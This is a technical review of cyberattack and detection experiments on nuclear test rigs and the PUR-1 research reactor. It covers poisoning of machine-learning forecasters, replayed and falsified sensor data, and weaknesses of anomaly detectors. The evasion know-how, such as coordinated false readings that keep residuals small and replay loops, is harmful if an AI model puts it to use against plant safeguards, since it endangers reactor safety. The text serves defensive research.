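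Attack experiments such as *GPUHammer*, by contrast, do not measure how often memory fails by itself. But *GPUHammer* does show that flipping the highest exponent bit of a 16-bit weight can destroy a model's accuracy, even when the weight is not carefully chosen. If random flips from radiation fall evenly across a weight's bits, one in 16 will hit that same bit. An engineer worried only about radiation would therefore still do well to limit internal values or switch to 8-bit weights.

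Error-correcting memory and triple voting work because independent faults seldom coincide, but a capable attacker can make faults coincide. Limits on internal values and signed checks of the weights do not depend on faults being rare, so they are useful against both radiation and attackers. Designers can use beam data to decide how often to run such checks to catch radiation faults. Testing whether the checks would stop an attacker requires deliberate attacks on the device by someone who knows how the checks work.

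## Experiments on test loops and control rigs

A model or chip that passes its own tests can still fail once engineers connect it to sensors, networks and a plant. Test rigs include some of that equipment. Argonne National Laboratory has a molten sodium loop fitted with sensors, but its researchers attacked only recordings from the loop. Georgia Tech and the University of Pittsburgh connected real controllers to simulated reactors.

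Real sensors drift and drop out in ways that a simulator's programmer may not expect, and real controllers have delays and limited memory. Some devices, such as FPGA controllers, also can't be imitated well in software, so researchers have to attach the physical hardware to the simulator, according to *Advanced Reactor Cyber Analysis and Development Environment (ARCADE) for University Research* by Maccarone, Hahn and colleagues. But none of these rigs contains nuclear fuel, and no experiment on them combined a live attack, a real physical process and a learned controller.

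### Attacks on a sodium loop's records

Argonne's Mechanisms Engineering Test Loop (METL) pumps molten sodium, a coolant in some advanced reactors, through vessels at up to about 650°C. A cold trap purifies the sodium by cooling it until oxygen and hydrogen impurities form crystals. Too little cooling leaves the impurities in the sodium, and too much can freeze the sodium in the pipes.

Blakely, Li and colleagues (2025), in *A Comprehensive AI-Driven Cybersecurity Framework for Advanced Nuclear Reactor Control Systems*, tested whether four kinds of detector could recognize attacks on the cold trap. They trained the detectors on 30 days of normal data from 214 of the loop's 11,899 sensor readings and control settings. To simulate attacks, they altered copies of recorded data, for example by shifting temperatures, delaying signals or replaying old readings. They assumed an attacker who could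 change data on the network but could not touch the equipment or bypass safety systems. The study covers 12 attack scenarios at five severities, from 1 to 100 percent of a chosen maximum, and reports 243 experiments.

Altering copies of the recordings was safe, and it let the team compare the same hours with and without an attack. But the attacks never affected the sodium. If an attacker made the cold trap seem too warm, a real controller would speed up the cooling fan, the sodium would get colder, and other thermometers would register the change. In an altered recording, the other readings stay as they were. This could make an attack easier to detect, because the untouched readings do not match the false one, or harder, because the recording does not show the physical damage. EE Power's *Machine Learning Aids Next Gen Nuclear Reactors* describes an earlier Argonne study on the same loop,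 in which researchers caused a physical cold trap fault by unplugging equipment. That is a better test of how a detector handles real sodium, though it was not a cyberattack.

### Four detection methods

Change-point detection identifies sudden shifts in individual sensors' readings. The detector learns each sensor's usual average and spread, then scores how sharply the readings jump and how much their variability changes. If a temperature normally moves by 0.2°C between readings, a jump of 2°C is ten times the usual change. The detector's overall score is the highest score of any sensor.

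A long short-term memory (LSTM) network is a neural network that keeps a running memory of a sequence. The Argonne team trained one for each sensor. Each network took the past 25 minutes of data from all the sensors as input and predicted the next value of its own sensor. The team treated a large prediction error as suspicious.

Correlation checks test whether pairs of readings still move together. If a flow and a temperature normally have a correlation of 0.9 and it falls to 0.3, the violation is the difference, 0.6. The team also checked whether changes in one reading still helped to predict later changes in another, and used decision trees to capture more complicated relationships.

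An autoencoder compresses all the readings from one moment into a few numbers, here four, and then estimates the original readings from them. Because it was trained only on normal data, its estimates should be poor when the combination of readings is abnormal.

| Method | Mean AUC | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change-point detection | 0.785 | 0.219 | 1.000 |
| LSTM networks | 0.636 | 0.568 | 0.823 |
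| Correlation checks | 0.621 | 0.000 | 0.823 |
| Autoencoder | 0.580 | 0.091 | 0.920 |

Even at the best average, a moment under attack scored higher than a normal one less than four times in five. That might help an analyst decide which hours to examine first, but it makes a poor alarm. The team set the alarm threshold for change-point detection so that 5 percent of normal training scores exceeded it, and the thresholds for the neural networks so that 15 percent did. With a reading every 30 seconds, those thresholds would produce roughly 144 and 432 false alarms a day, unless the plant waited for several high scores in a row.

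It is somewhat unclear what the averages include. A later paper, *AI-Driven Cybersecurity Testbed for Nuclear Infrastructure* (Blakely, Li and colleagues, 2025), reports 15 scenarios and 300 experiments but gives the same four averages to three decimal places. The 57 additional experiments should have changed at least one of them. The paper also calls coordinated attacks on several sites the easiest to detect, with an AUC of 0.739, but gives a higher AUC, 0.903, for attacks that break physical relationships between sensors.

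### Why the simplest method did best

Change-point detection had the best average in 10 of the 12 scenarios, and many of the scenarios suited it. In one, where the data showed valves opening and closing chaotically, the method reached an AUC of 0.890. A set of attacks with more slow drifts might have produced a different ranking.

The methods also learned from different data. At first, the neural networks learned to expect nearly constant readings, which made attacks hard to tell from ordinary noise. The team therefore trained them and the correlation checks only on periods when many readings were changing, discarding about 80 to 90 percent of the steady periods. Change-point detection learned from all the data. If the test hours were mostly steady, the other methods were tested on conditions that were rare in their training data.

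Averaging probably made the LSTM networks perform even worse. Their anomaly score was the average squared error over all sensors, so an attack on a few sensors had little effect on it. For example, if an attack on three of 214 sensors makes their squared errors ten times as large, the average rises by only 13 percent. Averaging does not explain the autoencoder's poor performance, because the autoencoder used the error of its worst sensor. The team tuned each method only a little and expects more tuning to improve the results.

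Change-point detection did badly against an attack that rounded readings, for example from 23.47291 to 23.5, and added random noise. Rounding removed the small fluctuations of a real sensor, so the false data varied less than the true data and the method's AUC fell below 0.5. An engineer could add an alarm for unusually steady readings. The LSTM networks did best against this attack, but their AUC was only 0.689.

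### Why stronger attacks were no easier to detect

Severity made little difference to detection, although a larger false reading ought to be easier to detect. The strongest positive correlation between severity and AUC in any scenario was 0.249. In some scenarios the correlation was negative, reaching −0.280 for an attack that spread delays from sensor to sensor. Blakely and colleagues suggest that higher intensity may help to camouflage such attacks, but chance is a simpler explanation. Each scenario had about 20 runs (four methods at five severities), and with 20 points a correlation must be stronger than about 0.44 in either direction to be unlikely to arise by chance.

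The team's main explanation is that a detector either catches an attack or misses it, and that varying the severity within the chosen range seldom changed the outcome. The settings in the later paper support this for some attacks. False temperature offsets ranged from 0.02 to 2 degrees. Delays ranged from 0.3 to 30 seconds, but the detectors received only one reading every 30 seconds, so every delay except the longest was shorter than the gap between readings.

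However, this makes one of the best results hard to explain. Change-point detection reached an average AUC of 0.887 in a scenario where the attacker delayed commands and the measurements that should follow them. If most of the delays were too short to show up in the data, the detector may have responded to some difference in how the team processed the attacked and normal recordings. That would also explain why severity mattered so little.

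The extreme scores raise the same suspicion. An AUC of 0 means that the detector rated every normal moment as more suspicious than every attacked one, so it separated the two perfectly but in reverse. A scenario with falsified temperatures produced AUCs of both 0 and 1 in different runs. The attack software has a setting that passes data through unaltered, so the team could test for a processing error by checking that the detectors score this data as normal.

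Argonne's follow-up addresses several of these weaknesses. *Physics-Bounded Robustness Evaluation of Anomaly Detectors for Industrial Control Systems* (Blakely, 2026) describes a plan to test eight detectors with 134 days of data. The plan grades attacks by physics instead of percentage. The mildest stay within the variation already seen on the loop, and the most severe break physical limits, so any useful detector must catch them. Each hour-long attack counts as one case, because the roughly 70 overlapping windows within it contain nearly the same data. The study will report how many attacks each detector catches at false-positive rates of 1 and 5 percent. In April 2026 the team was still generating the attacks.

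### Checking the loop against physics

PRO-AID, Argonne's diagnostic tool, checks readings against physical laws instead of past data. It first fills gaps in the instruments with virtual sensors, which are values calculated from nearby measurements. For example, if 5 kilograms of sodium enter a junction each second and 3 leave through one branch, 2 must leave through the other, even if that branch has no flow meter.

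The tool then checks the real and virtual readings against the conservation of mass, momentum and energy. A residual that stays outside its normal uncertainty means a sensor, a component or an assumption in the model is wrong. Several faults can produce the same residual, so PRO-AID ranks them by probability. Suppose a drifting thermometer and a blocked pipe seem equally likely at first, and the observed residual is four times as likely with the thermometer fault as with the blockage. The odds that the thermometer is at fault are then 4 to 1, a probability of 80 percent. If a second, independent residual is three times as likely with the thermometer fault, the odds become 12 to 1 and the probability rises to 92 percent.

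The Argonne team demonstrated the approach on a heat exchanger beside the cold trap. There, hot sodium on its way into the trap heats the purified sodium on its way out. The team added 5°C and some noise to the recorded temperature of the sodium between the exchanger and the trap.

An example with invented temperatures shows why this creates a contradiction. Suppose the hot stream cools from 350°C to 250°C while the returning stream warms from 230°C to 330°C, so the streams are 20 degrees apart at both ends. If the 250°C reading changes to 255°C, the hot stream seems to lose 5 percent less heat. But the streams now appear to be 25 degrees apart at one end, which raises the average gap (on the logarithmic scale that engineers use for heat exchangers) to 22.4 degrees. That larger gap should drive 12 percent more heat through the metal between the streams, which conflicts with the apparent 5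 percent drop.

Like other consistency checks, this one exposes a false reading but not its cause. To distinguish an attack from a faulty thermometer, Blakely and colleagues point to a pipe heater that should switch off above 250°C. The falsified temperature was above that, but the heater stayed on. They argue that if the thermometer had merely been faulty, the heater would have responded to its reading and switched off.

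The argument is weak because the heater in the recording had already responded to the true temperature before the team altered the data. An attacker who falsified the reading on its way to the heater's controller would make the heater switch off, just as a faulty thermometer would. The mismatch would reveal an attacker only if they altered the monitor's data but not the controller's.

In another example, the team altered two temperatures together, and the heat exchanger check barely changed. They expected other physical checks to fail but did not report how often these would catch the attack.

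PRO-AID therefore has less evidence behind it as an attack detector than the learned methods do. The learned methods have scores from more than 200 runs, including clear failures, although some of the scores are doubtful. PRO-AID has only a few worked examples, with no detection rate or false-alarm rate. Because it relies on physical laws, there is good reason to expect it to catch unfamiliar attacks too, whereas a learned detector may depend on how its training data were chosen. But nobody has reported running both on the same attacks and the same weeks of normal operation, so the study cannot establish which is better.

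### Clues in network traffic

Network records might identify the cause of a fault when process readings cannot. Savannah River National Laboratory studied this with a mobile furnace that melts and dilutes weapons-usable nuclear material at remote sites. Fink, Moore and Vann (2025), in *Small Modular Reactor*, used the furnace as a stand-in for a small modular reactor because none was operating in the United States. The furnace's network carried about 4,500 packets of data a second.

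Packet timing was enough to distinguish classes of device. Irregular timing also seemed to coincide with events in the operators' log, and messages from an air-filter system became more regular after the furnace restarted. But traffic between the furnace's controller and its operator screen showed no such link to restarts. With many devices and few events, some matches will occur by chance. Fink and colleagues found that interpreting the traffic still required prior knowledge of the system. These early results do not include a detection rate for attacks.

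Argonne has since built equipment that simultaneously records a facility's network traffic, security alerts and process readings, and has shared data with Savannah River.

### Poisoning an autonomous control system

Georgia Tech's testbed connects a detailed simulator of a pressurized water reactor to a real programmable logic controller. *Autonomous System Inference, Trojan, and Adversarial Reprogramming Attack and Defense* (Spirito and Lamb, 2023) describes attacks on an autonomous control system that reads 70 plant variables from this controller every 50 milliseconds. The system has three learned models. One detects malfunctions, another determines whether a steam generator is in a steady state, and the third forecasts the steam generator's flows and water levels.

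The researchers built each of the three models in two designs, one tuned by hand and one made with automated machine learning, in which a program tries many model types and settings and keeps the best. For each model in each design, they attacked the training data, the live data and the model itself, for a total of 18 attacks. *Cyber-resilience of machine learning-based digital twins for reactor autonomous control systems* (Yockey, 2023) also describes a version built entirely in software around a less detailed reactor simulator.

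The imagined attacker was an insider who had physical access to the control network during a shutdown and fully understood the system. In the training-data attack, this person replaced the recorded feedwater flow to one steam generator with its maximum value throughout. The system then retrained on the poisoned data. The table gives the forecaster's average error, in the study's units.

| Reactor power | Hand-tuned, before | Hand-tuned, after | Automated, before | Automated, after |
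|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady | 0.20 | below 3.25 | 0.017 | 3.25 |
| Changing | 0.20 | 5.02 | 0.014 | 7.18 |

While power was changing, the poisoning made the hand-tuned forecaster's error about 25 times as large and the automated one's about 520 times as large. The automated forecaster was much more accurate than the hand-tuned one before the attack and less accurate after it. The other two models hardly changed, so the malfunction detector would not have flagged the bad forecasts.

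The hand-tuned forecaster predicted too little flow, which could lead a control system to add too much water. The automated one predicted about 210 kilograms a second too much, which could leave the steam generator short of water. These consequences are inferences, because the experiment did not include the model that would choose control actions. Spirito and Lamb expect safety systems to compensate and consider a shutdown and an investigation the most plausible result.

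They also reported that a false valve position in the live data could cause an unnecessary trip. Attacks on the models themselves mattered less, partly because retraining tends to overwrite the changes. They gave no comparable error figures for either kind of attack.

The journal version, *Cyber threat assessment of machine learning driven autonomous control systems*, overstates its results when it concludes that the two designs were similarly resilient, "proving that neither is inherently more secure". The comparison rests on the researchers' ratings of each attack's likelihood and impact as low, medium or high. They rated poisoning as a smaller risk for the automated design, although its forecasts became worse, because they expected its errors to trip the reactor before causing serious damage. Poisoning one variable cannot show that the designs are equally secure or that one is generally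 better.

A plant could catch poisoning this crude by testing every retrained model on a protected set of normal data before using it, since a 25-fold increase in error would be obvious. That test would probably miss a model that an attacker trained to fail only in rare conditions. *Enhancing Cybersecurity of Nuclear Systems using Machine Learning/Artificial Intelligence*, a Georgia Tech presentation by Zhang, recommends using AI as an assistant with no decision or control privileges, which would limit the harm from a poisoned forecast.

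### A controller that cannot read its data

A controller normally has to decrypt a reading before using it, so an intruder inside the controller can read the decrypted data. Fully homomorphic encryption avoids this by letting the controller calculate with encrypted numbers. Lois, Sabo and colleagues (2025) used this method to control the coolant temperature of a simulated small reactor cooled by molten salt, in *Employing a Hardware-in-the-Loop Approach to Realize a Fully Homomorphic Controller*.

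A miniature version of the scheme uses a secret key of 7. To encrypt the number 3, it picks a random number, such as 52, and calculates 52 × 7 + 10 × 3 + 1 = 395. The final 1 is random noise, which makes the key harder to work out. The encrypted number is the pair (52, 395). Encrypting 2 in the same way, with a random number of 31 and noise of −1, gives (31, 236).

A controller without the key can subtract one pair from the other to get (21, 159). Someone with the key then calculates 159 − 21 × 7 = 12. Dividing by 10 and rounding gives 1, which is 3 − 2. The controller does the subtraction without learning either number or the answer. The real scheme uses a list of numbers as its key and a larger kind of encrypted number for multiplication.

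The team's controller subtracted the measured temperature from the target and multiplied the difference by a fixed number, called the gain, to get a command for the control rods. It ran on a BeagleBone Black, a small computer with a 1 GHz processor and 512 MB of memory, about the same as the largest industrial controllers that Dahm and colleagues describe. Sandia's ARCADE software connected it to the simulated reactor.

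Each control cycle took 115 milliseconds without encryption and 151 with it. Both figures include a fixed 100-millisecond wait for the controller to finish its calculation, so the remaining time more than tripled, from 15 to 51 milliseconds, mainly because encryption expanded each 4-byte signal to 48 bytes. The extra delay did not visibly harm control of the coolant temperature, which changes slowly.

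When the team raised the target from 640°C to 650°C, the encrypted and ordinary controllers behaved similarly, but neither reached the target because their simple control rule applies less correction as the temperature approaches it. Engineers usually solve this by adding a running total of past errors to the rule. Lois and colleagues plan to try that next, but encryption makes it harder because noise builds up in the total at every step.

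The key was also far too short to protect a real plant. It had only five numbers, so an ordinary computer could recover it, and secure schemes of this kind typically need hundreds or more. With a key of 1,000 numbers in the same format, each signal would grow to about 8,000 bytes and need 32 messages instead of one on the industrial network used in the experiment. The encrypted gain would grow from 3,456 bytes to about 96 MB. The reported delay therefore doesn't show how fast a secure version would run.

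Lois and colleagues considered only an eavesdropper. They also claim that the method protects the integrity of commands, but an attacker can change an encrypted number without having the key or knowing the original number. In the miniature example, adding 10 to the second number in (52, 395) gives (52, 405), which decrypts to 4 instead of 3. Anyone with the public key can also encrypt a false temperature. Ordinary message authentication could stop outsiders from doing either, but not someone who had taken over the controller and its authentication key.

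Like covert cognizance, encryption does not protect against a false reading from the sensor itself. It can make the error harder to notice, because the controller cannot easily check whether an encrypted reading is plausible. The plant would have to check readings before encrypting them and limit rod commands after decrypting them. The equipment that does this would have access to the unencrypted values and would need its own protection.

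## Experiments on a working reactor

Unlike the test rigs, PUR-1, a research reactor at Purdue University in Indiana, contains nuclear fuel. Purdue built it in 1962 and replaced its analog instrumentation and control with digital equipment in 2019. It was the first US reactor licensed for fully digital controls and is still the only one, according to Purdue University's *At the nation’s only all-digital nuclear reactor, engineers conduct the first experiments* (2026). When the digital reactor opened, its supervisor, Clive Townsend, spoke of the need to explore the vulnerabilities of digital technology as well as its strengths (Purdue University, 2019). Researchers have since used PUR-1 to test attack detectors, a digital twin and remote control.

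### A small reactor and a false reading

PUR-1 normally makes no more than 10 kilowatts of heat. A large power reactor makes around 3,000 megawatts, or 300,000 times as much. Water circulates through PUR-1's core without pumps, in a pool about 5 meters deep. In one experiment that Theos and colleagues cite, the water near the surface warmed by only about 1°C in five hours.

The difference matters most after a trip. Decay heat starts at roughly 6.5 percent of the earlier power, which is 650 watts at PUR-1 and almost 200 megawatts at a large plant, where it can melt the fuel if cooling fails. Researchers can therefore try an unproven controller at PUR-1 with little danger, but they cannot test there how it would perform under high pressure or after a coolant pump fails.

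The new digital instruments soon gave a false reading without any attack. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) cited Purdue for running the reactor above its 12-kilowatt limit on several occasions between October 2019 and September 2020, and for not properly testing the new neutron instruments before relying on them. The NRC's *NRC to Conduct Special Inspection at Purdue University* (2020) gives a calibration error as the cause. Staff calculate the core's power from the radioactivity of gold foil. In the NRC's *Event Notification Report for February 28, 2021* (2021), they state that recalculations put the power as high as 15.5 kilowatts, or 129.2 percent of the limit, with no effect on safety.

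True Miller, the current supervisor, told Purdue University that the analog system showed the power to within about 5 percent and the digital one shows it to a fraction of a watt. That fine resolution did not prevent an error of several kilowatts. A model trained on data from those months would have treated the error as normal. Comparing instruments would not have exposed it either if they all shared the bad calibration.

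### Eight staged events

Dahm and colleagues used PUR-1 to test whether machine-learning models can distinguish cyberattacks from malfunctions. They staged eight events around the reactor's trip button. In the first, an operator pressed the button and the reactor tripped normally. In two others the trip failed, once because of a cyberattack and once because of a malfunction. Three events falsified one, two or three signals, and the last two were a heavy and a light denial-of-service attack. Combinations of these events gave 14 system states, one normal and 13 abnormal.

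The data set had about 13.8 million points from 67 process signals, such as neutron counts, and a much smaller set from 11 network signals. Of the process points, 13.4 million came from normal operation. The team collected these between August 2022 and June 2023, and at one reading per signal per second they cover about 56 hours. The abnormal process data consisted of only four 26-minute sets.

The team imitated a failed trip without disabling the real trip system. They took recordings of normal operation and changed only the signal from the trip button, so the data looked as if an operator had pressed the button and nothing had happened. To imitate sensor spoofing, they then replaced up to three of the signals on the operators' console with readings from real trips, so those signals showed a normal shutdown while the others showed a reactor still at power.

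The denial-of-service attacks used real traffic. About 30 packets a second normally passed between the control network and the monitoring workstation, and the attacks raised this to about 870 or 24,000. None of the attacks changed what the reactor was doing, so this experiment, like Argonne's on the sodium loop, tested detectors on realistic data but did not test how a plant responds.

### Telling an attack from a malfunction

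The team arranged three classifiers in layers. The first used the process signals to classify the reactor's state as normal or abnormal. The second checked network traffic for denial-of-service attacks. If the first detected an abnormal state, the third checked the process signals for falsified data.

| Process signals | Network traffic | Falsified data | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | Normal | Not checked | Normal |
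| Abnormal | Normal | No | Malfunction or other cause |
| Abnormal | Normal | Yes | False data |
| Normal | Flooded | Not checked | Denial of service |
| Abnormal | Flooded | No | Other cause and denial of service |
| Abnormal | Flooded | Yes | False data and denial of service |

Random forests did best of the five kinds of model the team compared. A random forest combines the results of many decision trees, each of which classifies the readings through a series of yes-or-no tests. Each decision used the previous 20 seconds of data. The second and third classifiers reached an F1 score of 100 percent. The first reached 99.7 percent, missing 6 of 1,252 abnormal cases and raising no false alarms in 37,560 normal ones.

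Together, the three classifiers made two errors in 11,023 cases. However, the test included only three cases of false data alone and six of denial of service alone, one of which the classifiers got wrong.

The test cases may also have been too similar to the training cases. The 20-second windows started one second apart, so neighboring windows shared 19 seconds of data. The paper does not specify whether the team shuffled the windows before dividing them into training and test sets. If the team did, most of the test data also appeared in the training set.

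A harder test combined denial of service with false data in two signals that the team had not falsified during training. The first classifier still raised no false alarms, but it missed 361 of 1,540 abnormal cases, or 23 percent. The third classifier labeled every case as false data, which was correct for 1,541 cases and wrong for the other 5,981. It therefore could not distinguish spoofing from other causes, and its F1 score fell to 34 percent.

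Even when it works, the third classifier detects only falsified readings. It treats any other abnormal process data as non-cyber, even if an attack caused it. If an intruder disabled the trip system without falsifying any readings, the classifiers would give the same result as for a broken wire.

### Denial of service and missing data

A flood of packets is easy to recognize when it raises traffic from 30 packets a second to 870, and the second classifier made no mistakes even in the harder test. The flood can also interfere with the other two classifiers, because the readings they need travel over the same network. Dahm and colleagues note that denial of service may disrupt the collection of process data.

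They also tried giving one model both process and network data. Random forests and single decision trees then separated normal from abnormal cases perfectly, but the two kinds of data arrived at different rates and were hard to synchronize. A combined model also needs a rule for missing inputs. If it fills a gap with the last good reading, for example, an attacker can hide a change in the plant by flooding the network just before making the change.

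### What moving to edge hardware would change

Dahm and colleagues assumed that the attacker could not reach the field sensors or the AI, and they ran the models on an unrestricted workstation. They excluded attacks on the sensors partly because the PUR-1 testbed could not accommodate them. They also argued that most field sensors in nuclear systems are analog and that no publicly known cyberattack had started at one.

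A random forest would probably run fast enough on edge hardware. A forest of 100 trees, each 20 levels deep, needs at most 2,000 comparisons per decision, which a 1 GHz processor can finish in well under a millisecond. Training took up to about 800 seconds on the workstation, but an edge device would not have to train the model itself. Single decision trees performed almost as well and trained much faster.

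A bigger problem is that the attacker can already reach Layer 1, so it would no longer be reasonable to assume that the attacker cannot access a model running on a controller there. A model beside one pump might also receive only that pump's signals, which would give it fewer independent readings to compare. The experiment did not cover tampering with the stored forest, hardware faults or a processor that also has to run a control program.

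### Finding the falsified signal

Two other PUR-1 studies trained models only on attack-free data, so they did not need examples of each attack. *A One-Class Explainable AI Framework for Identification of Non-Stationary Concurrent False Data* (Dahm, Theos and colleagues, 2025) used a neural network with a running memory to predict the reactor's behavior from eight signals. The program raised an alarm when the residual, the difference between predicted and measured behavior, passed a threshold that adapted to recent data. It detected false data, including data that showed a false trip, with more than 93 percent accuracy and less than 1 percent false positives.

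Vasili and colleagues used an autoencoder, a network that compresses readings and then reconstructs them. They trained it on 47 recordings of full power cycles, each about 90 minutes long, and also collected 24 shorter recordings of trips. In their attack, an operator trips the reactor while the attacker replays readings from steady operation. The attacker repeats the same 20 seconds five times, much like the 21-second loop at Natanz.

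A large reconstruction error shows that something is wrong. In a real trip, neutron counts and power fall while the rod drives move inward. Suppose the attacker replays a power reading of 100 percent during a trip. The autoencoder has learned how the signals change together, so it might reconstruct that reading as 10 percent. The error for power is then 90 percentage points, while the errors for the untouched signals may remain small. But a false reading also affects how the network reconstructs the true ones, so the falsified signal does not always have the largest error.

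Both studies therefore used Shapley values, which divide a model's output among its inputs. Suppose an anomaly score is 1 when the power reading and rod position are both typical. The score rises to 7 with only the actual power reading, to 2 with only the actual rod position, and to 10 with both. Power therefore adds 6 if it comes first (7 − 1) and 8 if it comes second (10 − 2), an average of 7. The rod position adds 1 or 3, an average of 2. The two averages add up to the whole increase of 9, and power's larger share makes it the more likely source of the anomaly.

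Nine signals have 512 possible combinations, few enough to try them all. But if the program treats every second of a 100-second attack separately, it has 900 inputs and far too many combinations to try. Vasili and colleagues therefore group the seconds into windows and calculate each signal's contribution in each window. This also shows when the falsification started and ended.

They replayed between one and six of the nine signals, and in every case their method identified the number of falsified signals and the duration of the attack with at least 95 percent accuracy. This is encouraging because with six false signals, the true ones were in the minority. But they never replayed the three signals that showed whether each control rod was moving in, moving out or holding still. If they had replayed all nine, the autoencoder would have received a real recording of steady operation and should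 have reconstructed it well, leaving the joins between repetitions as the main sign of the attack.

The prediction method has a different weakness. Vasili and colleagues note that it relies on predicting one critical signal and on the attacker not knowing which one. If the attacker falsifies that signal, the method may not work.

In the earlier study, Dahm and colleagues also define successful detection. They call false data undetectable if the data differ from the true readings by less than a small threshold, and harmful if they differ by more than a larger one. Detection succeeds if an alarm sounds between the two. If the thresholds are 2 and 10 percent of full power and the false reading drifts from the true one by 0.1 percentage points a second, staff have 80 seconds between the first possible alarm and the start of harm.

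In practice the detector has only the residual, which a coordinated set of false readings can keep small, as control theory shows.

### 864 false alarms a day

A detector that makes one decision a second makes 86,400 a day, so a false-positive rate of 1 percent would produce 864 false alarms a day. If the reactor suffered one 100-second attack a year and the detector flagged every second of it, those 100 correct alarms would be among about 315,000 false ones. Even during one of PUR-1's hour-and-a-half power cycles, staff would get about 57 false alarms.

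Waiting for several alarms in a row may not prevent enough false alarms, because a single bad reading stays in a 20-second window for 20 consecutive decisions. If false alarms were independent, three in a row would occur only about once every 12 days, but the 864 false alarms might come from about 43 bad readings, each of which would pass the three-in-a-row test. Forty-three interruptions a day are still too many for a control room, although an analyst could review them later.

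Outliers in PUR-1's data make false alarms hard to avoid. Dahm and colleagues found 107,555 outliers among roughly 13 million readings from periods of operation, or about 0.8 percent. If outliers occurred independently in nine signals at that rate, about 7 percent of seconds would contain at least one. A detector has to ignore nearly all of these and still catch an attack. Missing values were more common overall but occurred in clusters and only during shutdown, which suggests that the fault was in the network rather than the sensors.

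The classification study had no false alarms in 37,560 normal cases, equal to only about ten hours of operation at one decision a second. If the cases were independent, the true rate could still be as high as about seven false alarms a day, at 95 percent confidence. The windows overlap, so the evidence is weaker than that. A better test would run the detector for months, through maintenance and instrument replacements, and count how often staff had to investigate.

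### A digital twin with a separate rod

In August 2026, Theos and colleagues reported how closely PUR-1's digital twin follows the reactor. Operators raised the power from zero to 10 percent and then 65 percent, returned it to zero, and repeated the cycle. The twin's power estimate differed from the measured power by 9.2 percent on average. The team attributes this difference mainly to errors in its estimates of how strongly each control rod affects the reactor, and to errors that pass from one model to the next.

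An average error of that size limits how well the twin can detect sensor spoofing. If an attacker falsified the power by 5 percent, the twin's error could hide the change. The team could remove part of the error by recalibrating the rod estimates, but would have to make sure the readings used for recalibration were accurate.

The twin is less accurate for quantities that the plant does not measure continuously. One of its neural networks estimates neutron density throughout the core. Its estimates differed from a detailed simulation by 3.6 percent on average, but by up to 70 percent in places, mostly where there were few neutrons. Their average error against gold-foil measurements was 17.8 percent. An attacker who corrupted this model might go unnoticed for longer, because there are no live sensor readings to check it against.

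The twin has to finish each update within a second to keep pace with the reactor. Sending up to 2,000 encrypted signals took about 390 milliseconds, which left 610 for everything else. The power calculation always finished in time. The neutron map sometimes took too long because of the time needed to draw the three-dimensional picture, but other programs could use the result before it appeared on screen.

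The encryption keys came from quantum key distribution, which sends keys as quantum signals so that eavesdropping leaves traces. The group tested these keys with three ciphers: the one-time pad and two ordinary ciphers, AES-256 and ASCON. Stylianos Chatzidakis, who leads the research, told Purdue University that quantum encryption is unbreakable, but that is true at most of the one-time pad.

The twin receives data from PUR-1 through a one-way data diode and sends commands only to CERVEROS, a testbed in the reactor pool with its own controller, sensors and motor. The motor moves an auxiliary rod containing indium, which absorbs neutrons. The twin can therefore slightly change the reactor's power without sending anything to PUR-1's control system.

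This arrangement is a physical form of segregation, and its safety depends on how weak the rod is. The rod's strength is measured by the reactivity it adds, where reactivity is the fraction by which each generation of neutrons exceeds the last. About 0.75 percent of PUR-1's neutrons emerge seconds or minutes after fission, and these delayed neutrons slow any change in power as long as the reactivity stays well below that fraction. With the delayed-neutron data that Theos and colleagues give, a rod that adds a reactivity of 0.02 percent would eventually make power grow by about 3 percent every ten seconds. A rod ten times as strong would make it grow by about 74 percent in the same time. Both figures ignore the initial jump in power and the effects of heating. With the weaker rod, operators have plenty of time to respond to a wrong command or a lost connection.

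Using real equipment also exposed problems that a simulation might have missed. The ultrasonic sensor that measured the auxiliary rod's position picked up reflections from nearby objects and gave false positions. The team moved the sensor and averaged its readings. Averaging reduces noise but delays detection of real movement.

### Control when messages go missing

A remote controller must respond sensibly when readings stop arriving. Theos and colleagues compare a conventional controller for the auxiliary rod with a predictive one that the group published separately in 2026. The conventional controller calculates each command from the difference between measured and target power. The predictive controller estimates the reactor's state from recent data, then uses a model to choose a series of rod movements that should reach the target within limits on power, reactivity and rate of change.

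For example, suppose the power is 50 percent, the target is 60, and a simple controller raises the power each second by a tenth of the gap between the reading and the target. If the reading freezes at 50 percent for 15 seconds, the controller keeps adding one percentage point a second and the power reaches 65. A predictive controller would account for the expected effect of its earlier commands and slow the increase as the predicted power approached 60.

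The twin also has a Kalman filter that can rely on the physics model alone when measurements are missing. If every second without data adds an independent error of 0.1 percentage points, the uncertainty grows with the square root of time and reaches 1 point after 100 seconds. A steady error in the model would accumulate faster, so the controller needs a time limit after which it holds the rod still or hands over to a simpler system.

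Theos and colleagues plot how both controllers responded to a change of target during bursts of lost data, but do not quantify how much better the predictive one did. They tested the controllers only with missing data, not false readings.

The filter checks for false readings with a chi-square test. At the paper's example setting, ordinary noise would trigger it 5 percent of the time, or 4,320 times a day. The team therefore suggests counting alarms over time, so that a brief change of target is not mistaken for a lasting fault. This reduces false alarms but gives an attacker more time.

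### Remote adjustment of reactor power

On July 13, 2026, Idaho National Laboratory announced the first remote, automatic adjustment of a research reactor's power in real time. Patel (2026), in *Purdue Nuclear Reactor Test Demonstrates Remote, Automated Power Control*, reported a similar US first by Purdue engineers in September, probably the same work.

The team first used a conventional control loop, with no learned model in charge. It then added a reinforcement-learning model, which ran in a simulation of the reactor's physics. The system moved an auxiliary rod remotely from Idaho to smooth out small changes in power, and nobody on site moved a control rod by hand.

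The reactor's own safety controls could override the remote system at any time, and the auxiliary rod may have added separation. If the July demonstration sent commands only to the testbed, as the twin in the August paper does, an intruder who took over the computers in Idaho could have moved that rod but not the reactor's three main ones. The operators could still have tripped the reactor.

The demonstration showed that a remote system can make small adjustments to a real reactor over a long distance. The announcements give no figures for the accuracy, delay or running time of the learned model or the control loop, so they do not show that the model was better. They also describe no test with false readings or a broken link. Chatzidakis said the work greatly expands the control experiments researchers can do at PUR-1. A useful next experiment would compare the two controllers when readings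 are false or the link is broken.

### Trials on other research reactors

In the August paper, Theos and colleagues describe a digital twin of Idaho State University's AGN-201, a small training reactor. The twin works in near real time to identify the reactor's state, make forecasts and detect anomalies. This contradicts Seungjin Kim, who heads Purdue's nuclear engineering school and told Purdue University that no other university has a digital twin of a real reactor that can use the reactor's own signals. One of the AGN-201 studies Theos and colleagues cite is about detecting signs of nuclear proliferation. That problem is related because someone misusing a reactor, like a cyberattacker, may try to hide what the reactor is doing. However, a detector trained to recognize misuse may not recognize a cyberattack.

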